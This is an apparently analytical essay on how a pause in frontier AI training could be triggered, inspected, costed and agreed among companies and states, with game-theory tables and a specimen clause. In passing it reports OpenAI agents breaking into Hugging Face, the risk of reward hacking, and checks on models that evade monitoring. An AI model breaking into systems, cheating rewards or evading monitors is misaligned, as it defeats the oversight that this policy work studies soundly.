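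The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but this power does not clearly extend to a training run in Texas for a model not yet on sale in Europe. Britain has no AI law of this kind. Its Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make rules banning specified activities in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security, if existing law is not enough. Parliament must approve the rules within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. Ministers did not use the act even during the coronavirus pandemic, so they would probably hesitate to use it against a software company.

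Reporting rules will at least let governments hear about some incidents sooner. California requires a report within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will require one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

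### What stops and what continues

An order could stop the training of new models, further training of existing ones, or inference (running a finished model to get answers). A narrow order would forbid any change to the weights of models above a set size but let customers keep using models already on sale.

A company ordered to pause a training run would lose very little work. Developers regularly save the weights and everything else they need to resume, so the company would save a last copy and stop. That copy may be a powerful model, so the order should require secure storage and allow only supervised tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and activity records, which would also protect the evidence of what went wrong.

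Safety research should continue during a pause, but that would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research and development computing for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae. A pause could limit each company's safety computing to the share it reported beforehand, which inspectors could check more easily than the purpose of every experiment. The law would have to base that share on records from before the incident to prevent companies from inflating it.

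AI agents that do research are a bigger loophole. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work and taking part in more than 90 percent. The company had over 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. If such agents kept working through a pause, they could find better training methods that let the company make up much of the delay when training resumed. A pause ordered because research had sped up would therefore have to suspend these agents as well. Their work is ordinary inference, but a company that runs them on its own internal platform can switch it off without cutting off customers.

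OpenAI has adopted a small version of such a rule. When its monitoring system flags possibly dangerous activity by an internal agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How a pause would end

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no rule for ending an order. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by adopting weak rules, and a slow regulator could prolong it for years. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres that Congress could end only by passing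 a broader AI law that explicitly lifted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A deadlock in Congress would therefore keep construction stopped.

In an emergency, a pause of fixed length, such as 90 days, is more promising than an open-ended one, which is so expensive that officials might never order it. The pause could end sooner if outside investigators had found the cause of the incident and could no longer reproduce the incident after the company's repair. An independent panel could extend the pause only if it published its reasons. However, a company might simply wait for the 90 days to pass, and the panel would have to decide on an extension when the pressure to resume was greatest.

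### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart describe how governments could check each other's computing, and most of their methods would also work within one country. Companies have fewer ways to cheat than a hostile state, and a government that can send in inspectors can use simpler technology.

Checking begins with a register of chips. Manufacturers and distributors report where they sent each chip, and inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. A chip could instead prove its own location by replying to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key to show they are genuine, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

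Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. Each data centre would keep a record of its jobs and show that the unrecorded chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days it has 216 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million. The company would have to account for at least 74 percent of the site's chip-hours. If it had ten such sites and could combine them, it would have to account for more than 97 percent of the total, which is why a register that leaves out smaller sites is dangerous.

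A company could falsify these records, so inspectors would re-run a random sample of the jobs and compare the results. If 5 percent of the entries were false, checking 60 entries would find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would need a secure data centre that the company trusted with its secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states, but a national laboratory might be able to run one for domestic inspections. Re-running jobs would not reveal chips that the company never declared.

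Another method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. During training, the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

For a model with a trillion weights, each full exchange of data might involve 2 terabytes. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, each exchange would take more than two days, and a run with 10,000 exchanges would take over 60 years. If engineers compressed the data a hundredfold, the run would still take about 230 days, much longer than the pause. The limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which chips can generate attempts for a long time between exchanges.

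Finally, engineers could build controls into the hardware. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip records samples of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. Tampering with the enclosure destroys the chip. In another design, chips stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

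| Method | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | High |
| Limiting connections and other controls at the data centre | High |
| Deciding which data centres to monitor | Medium |
| Monitoring by software | Low |
| Location checks and usage controls built into chips | Low |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High |

These ratings come from Barnett, Scher and Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants a global halt, so they have little reason to understate how ready these methods are. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, but most of these methods are still proposals that no government uses to enforce a pause.

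Inspectors could check a 90-day pause in one country without the least developed methods. They could disconnect the chips that a company uses only for training, and an electricity meter would show if anyone turned them on again. Inspectors would need records, samples and connection limits mainly for chips that also serve customers. Employees could also report a large secret training run, since hundreds of people would probably know about it.

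### What 90 days would cost

In October 2025 Anthropic projected annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported. The midpoint, $23 billion, is a rough estimate and probably too low by now, since Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

If sales continue, the main loss is that the next model arrives 90 days late. Suppose that model would have raised revenue by half.

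| What stops | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training, for 90 days | 0.5 × $23 billion × 90/365 | $2.8 billion |
| Training and sales, for 90 days | $2.8 billion + $23 billion × 90/365 | $8.5 billion |
| Training, for 30 days | 0.5 × $23 billion × 30/365 | $0.9 billion |

These figures leave out any savings on electricity and any losses from customers who switch to a rival for good. The assumption about the next model matters most. If that model would have doubled revenue, the cost of the 90-day training pause doubles to $5.7 billion.

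In the condition for keeping a commitment, C is then $2.8 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million for each day that a company defied an order, or $1.8 billion over 90 days. Suppose that an order covered training, that the company was sure to pay the maximum, and that its reputation did not matter. The harm averted would still have to count for $1 billion in its decision. A company that could avert 30 percent of the harm and gave it a weight of 0.2 would comply only if the expected harm was at least about $17 billion:

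0.2 × 0.3 × $17 billion + $1.8 billion ≈ $2.8 billion

A 1 percent chance of a $1.7 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $17 billion, would be enough. Without the fine, the expected harm would have to be about $47 billion. If sales stopped as well as training, it would have to be about $112 billion even with the fine. The threshold would be about the same for a training pause alone at a company with three times the revenue, because the maximum fine is fixed in dollars. These companies are growing fast, so a share of revenue would be a better basis for the penalty.

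### How to make a pause cheaper

The simplest way to lower C is to let sales continue, which cuts the estimate by two-thirds. It also keeps the models available to hospitals, businesses and other customers that rely on them and would quickly demand an end to the pause if they lost access. A pause this narrow would not address a dangerous model already in use, so officials would need a separate power to withdraw one.

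A shorter pause costs each company less and worries investors less. Gizmodo cited an estimate that companies were on course to spend at least $700 billion on AI in 2026, and an open-ended halt would put much of that investment in doubt. A known end date lets a company keep its staff and its contracts for chips and electricity. But thirty days may be too short to find the cause of a serious incident, and a pause would achieve little if it ended before anyone understood the danger.

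Rehearsing a pause would also help, because a company that has never stopped a large run may discover that its saved copy doesn't load, or that nobody has the authority to suspend the research agents. Using the figures above, each day of delay costs about $32 million. A one-day rehearsal that prevented ten days of delay in restarting would pay for itself if the chance of a real pause was above 10 percent. Stopping one small cluster would cost far less and reveal many of the same faults.

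Inspectors could use the rehearsal to test their own methods, for instance by asking a few engineers to hide a training job and checking whether they could find it in the records. The company would also have to report what the stoppage had cost. Its executives would then find it harder to claim in a real emergency that a pause would ruin the company.

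## How rival companies and states could bind one another to a pause

A developer that stops training while its rivals continue bears the full cost of stopping but averts little of the harm. In the earlier example, such a promiser gave a harm of 40 a weight of 0.5 and could avert only 30 percent of it, so the benefit of stopping was 6 and the cost was 10. An agreement with rivals can improve both figures. If everyone who could cause the harm stops, the share averted, s, rises toward 1, and the cost, C, falls because nobody gets overtaken. But each party may do even better by signing the agreement and continuing to train.

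### Two kinds of race

Suppose there are two such developers, A and B. If both continue, all 40 units of harm remain, and each developer counts them as a loss of 20. If only A stops, 28 units remain, which A counts as a loss of 14. A also loses 10 in business, for a total loss of 24. B also loses 14 from the harm but gains a lead over A. If both stop, the harm disappears and each loses 2 because its products arrive late.

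If the lead is worth 15, the results are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −24, +1 |
| A continues | +1, −24 | −20, −20 |

A does better by continuing whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, A gets +1 by continuing instead of −2, and if B continues, A gets −20 instead of −24. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both continue and get −20, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if both paused.

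Now suppose the lead is worth only 8.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −24, −6 |
| A continues | −6, −24 | −20, −20 |

A still continues if B does, but prefers to stop if B stops. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these figures, A should stop if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will stop.

The first game turns into the second when the lead is worth less than 12. A greater danger has the same effect. If the harm were 60, a developer that continued alone would count 21 of that harm. Even with a lead worth 15, the developer would end up at −6, so it would rather stop with its rival. A frightening incident might therefore make possible an agreement that was impossible a month earlier.

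In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting a rival to stop doesn't help, because each side gains 3 by cheating a rival that has stopped. An expected penalty above 3 removes that gain. Inspection can also work without a penalty if the rival resumes as soon as it learns of the cheating. Its threat to resume is believable because it does better by continuing than by stopping alone. If gains and losses build up evenly over a 90-day pause, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for about 77 days. This estimate is too optimistic if a few weeks of secret training could settle the race.

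In the assurance game, inspection mostly serves to reassure the parties. Penalties are still useful, because a party may claim the lead is worth 8 to it when it is really worth 15.

### Which race is this one?

People who disagree about slowing AI mostly disagree about how much winning is worth. TheWrap reported that President Trump told reporters "whoever wins with AI wins", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said rushed regulation would lose the race to China. Both statements fit the first table. The view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is closer to the second. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he thinks slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

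Katja Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that the usual picture of an arms race may be wrong. If advanced AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it, being first is worth nothing, and a country can be better off staying out of the race even if others stay in.

The companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Stopping alone is the worst result in both tables, so short delays must harm the company less, or benefit it more, than the tables assume. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training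 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

For pauses of a month or two, the race among the leading American companies looks more like the assurance game. The race between the United States and China looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least as long as American leaders talk as they do now.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can promise to stop provided that enough of its rivals promise the same. This raises s, the share of the harm that a company's decision averts, for whoever signs last. Suppose three companies together could avert 70 percent of the harm, and two have signed a pledge that takes effect only when all three sign. The third company's signature now averts 70 percent of the harm instead of 30. The company values that at 0.5 × 0.7 × 40 = 14, which is more than the cost of 10.

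Whether a treaty takes effect depends heavily on how many states must ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 percent of all industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and several have not.

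Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called on the major AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the Tech Trenches blog, describes the offer as applying only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is a fair criticism of any condition that a single company can block. A pause would be harder to block if it required agreement only from companies that together hold a large share of the world's training compute.

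Rivals can also match each other's steps without signing an agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. Neither government could inspect the other's cuts, and Russia's compliance was later in doubt.

AI companies have begun to do this with information. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's record "in kind" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies give up far less by disclosing than by halting, but disclosure is a sensible first step because either side can stop after one round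 having lost little.

When rivals make the same promise, someone still has to check that they keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are at work but have not received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's delay also needs checking because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Embedded evaluators could certify both dates with almost no extra work.

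### Permission to cooperate

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, so a pact among AI companies to stop training could be illegal. Amodei has written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company could begin its safety work without an antitrust exemption. They may both be right, since agreeing on how to test a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to train one.

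The Defense Production Act might allow rival companies to agree to a pause. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress wrote the act to increase supply, so a court might not accept that defence for an agreement to pause.

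Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes any waiver. He argues that a few powerful companies from one country should not write the rules for everyone. Smaller developers do have reason to fear a pact that keeps the current leaders ahead. A narrow waiver would address much of these concerns if it covered only a pause of fixed length, required the companies to publish the terms, and let a public body decide when the pause starts.

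### Iran and the snapback

A penalty agreed between states needs someone willing to impose it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to solve this problem. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return other countries lifted sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any remaining party to the agreement could report a serious breach, and the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can ordinarily veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the resolution keeping them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

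The United States was the first country to leave the agreement, in May 2018, and it restored its own sanctions. The snapback gave Iran no comparable remedy. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreed limit was 3.67 percent. When the Trump administration tried to invoke the snapback in August 2020, 13 of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had already left the agreement.

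Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to start the procedure, less than two months before their power to do so expired. It then worked as intended. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

The reversed veto worked because it made reimposing sanctions the default. But a party still had to start the process, and the Europeans held back for six years because using their only penalty would probably end what remained of the agreement with Iran. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. An AI agreement would do better with penalties that are small enough to use early, apply to every party, and follow automatically from an inspector's finding.

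### What the proposals of 2026 would commit anyone to

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It did not specify the tools or commit the signers to using them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how far the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The statement is useful mainly because it let thousands of people know that senior staff at rival companies would like the option of slowing down. This knowledge can help somewhat in an assurance game, where each company is willing to slow down if it expects the others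 to do the same.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators in every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and then talks with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Only Altman matched Anthropic's commitment. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

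Amodei's second essay, from the end of November, comes much closer to a commitment with specific mechanisms. He wants a law that would let officials block the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Anthropic itself is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security research.

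Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that bound every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects to falling behind rivals, which an agreement could prevent, or to pausing at all.

### OpenAI's limits and the quarrel over the yardstick

Pachocki's November proposal has the clearest trigger of any company proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone (Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit, named anyone to declare that a company has reached it, or suggested a penalty for crossing it.

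Kaplan's reply shows how badly the choice of metric could go wrong. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures, which compare pretraining loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses to score finished models.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

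A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on initial training alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He prefers to combine tests on finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model internally.

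These are good objections to relying on loss alone, though Pachocki had already suggested using other measurements too. Kaplan's combination would catch more, but it would also give a reluctant company more to dispute. The simplest compromise is to start the pause when any one of two or three measures reaches its limit.

Any limit would also need frequent review. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its current model in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

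### Britain's compact and two plans for states

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. It would be based on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact has no trigger or penalty so far, and it may well be non-binding, as the G20's 2019 AI principles were (Turobov, 2025, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). The process is also slow, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the 2027 summit (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

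Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones, track chips, and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence. The halt would begin when the treaty took effect, without waiting for a danger sign. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to force, as a last resort.

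Of these plans, only this one has a P that might impress a great power. But its C is by far the largest, because the halt has no fixed end and covers research as well as training. The paper says that the political will does not yet exist. The plan's low threshold does look better now that Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A treaty with California's threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed those models.

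Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that states should prepare agreements before a crisis, so that they have something to sign when one comes. Nuclear safety provides a good precedent. In 1984 and 1985, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments turned them into two conventions within five months. A prepared text doesn't commit anyone, but it lets states sign sooner after an incident, while everyone's estimate of H is still high and objectors are quiet.

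| Proposal | Trigger | Who declares it | What happens to a party that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | None for slowing down | Evaluators report on safety practices | Bad publicity |
| Amodei, November | A capability threshold without matching safeguards | Public officials | Officials block training or release |
| OpenAI, November | A limit on perplexity and other measures | Not stated | Not stated |
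| Manchester Compact | None yet | Not stated | Nothing yet |
| MIRI draft | The treaty takes effect | The treaty's own bodies | Sanctions, and force in the last resort |

### Four objections

China may refuse to take part. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which makes it hard to present the plan there as a joint effort. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day pause would use up between a quarter and a half of that, so American companies could pause once without China and without losing their lead, but probably not three times in a row. A longer pause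 would need Chinese participation. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The US government might also refuse. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for Washington, and said their calls for regulation were a ploy if they didn't. They have since done a little of what he asked. Companies can go on exchanging data, admitting evaluators and delaying their own models without the government's permission. But they cannot protect each other from antitrust law or credibly threaten each other with fines, so if the White House is opposed, their promises are backed mostly by R. A prepared agreement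 would still be useful, because a president can change their mind after an incident, and a successor may hold a different view.

Some parties might keep working in secret. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a large training run, for the reasons in the previous section, but much more trouble finding a small team developing better training methods on a few hundred chips. Any pause would have this gap, but it matters less over 90 days than over five years, because a team that cannot run large experiments cannot easily tell which of its ideas work at full scale.

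The last objection is that a pause favours reckless companies, which can catch up while the careful ones that signed are held back. Anthropic makes this argument against pausing alone, and it is a strong argument against any pact that only a few cautious companies join. It is much weaker against a pause that starts only once most of the world's training compute is covered, and that ends if an outsider is about to overtake the signatories. A reckless company can then gain a few weeks at most. The remaining danger is that signatories will exaggerate an outsider's progress to escape the pause, so someone else must judge it.

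### A specimen clause

The following clause is for companies, under a law that permits the agreement.

A pause agreement could take effect when developers using 80 percent of frontier training compute have signed. Each signatory would first deposit 10 percent of its yearly revenue, and a court would award the deposit of any signatory in breach to a public fund. An independent assessor would have to rule on any reported loss of control over an AI system within 72 hours, and if it did not, the pause would begin. For 90 days, signatories would stop training, including reinforcement learning, on models above 10²⁵ operations, and suspend AI agents that do such research, but they could keep selling released models. Inspectors could visit any site without notice and would have to publish what they found. A signatory could leave by giving 14 days' public notice and forfeiting half its deposit. The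 pause would end early if the assessor found that a developer outside it was about to overtake every signatory.

| Part | Term | How it changes the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s and C | Most of those who could cause the harm stop together, and few rivals remain to overtake them |
| 2 | P | Silence starts the pause, so avoiding it takes a public effort, unlike the American silence over Egypt |
| 3 | C and s | A fixed length and continued sales limit the cost; suspending the agents stops companies from making up the delay |
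| 4 | P and R | A breach is likely to come out, and each signatory can see that the others have stopped |
| 5 | P | Cheating puts the whole deposit at risk, and no rival profits from inventing a breach |
| 6 | P | Leaving openly has a known price, lower than the price of cheating |
| 7 | s | Nobody has to continue a pause that has stopped averting the harm |

For the company with yearly revenue of $23 billion, the deposit is $2.3 billion and leaving would cost $1.15 billion. The 90-day training pause would cost it $2.8 billion, so it would stay only if averting the harm were worth at least the remaining $1.65 billion to it. Suppose it gives the harm a weight of 0.2, and its departure would end a pause that averts 80 percent of the harm. It would then stay if the expected harm were at least about $10 billion. If it were pausing alone with no fine, the expected harm would have to be at least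 about $47 billion.
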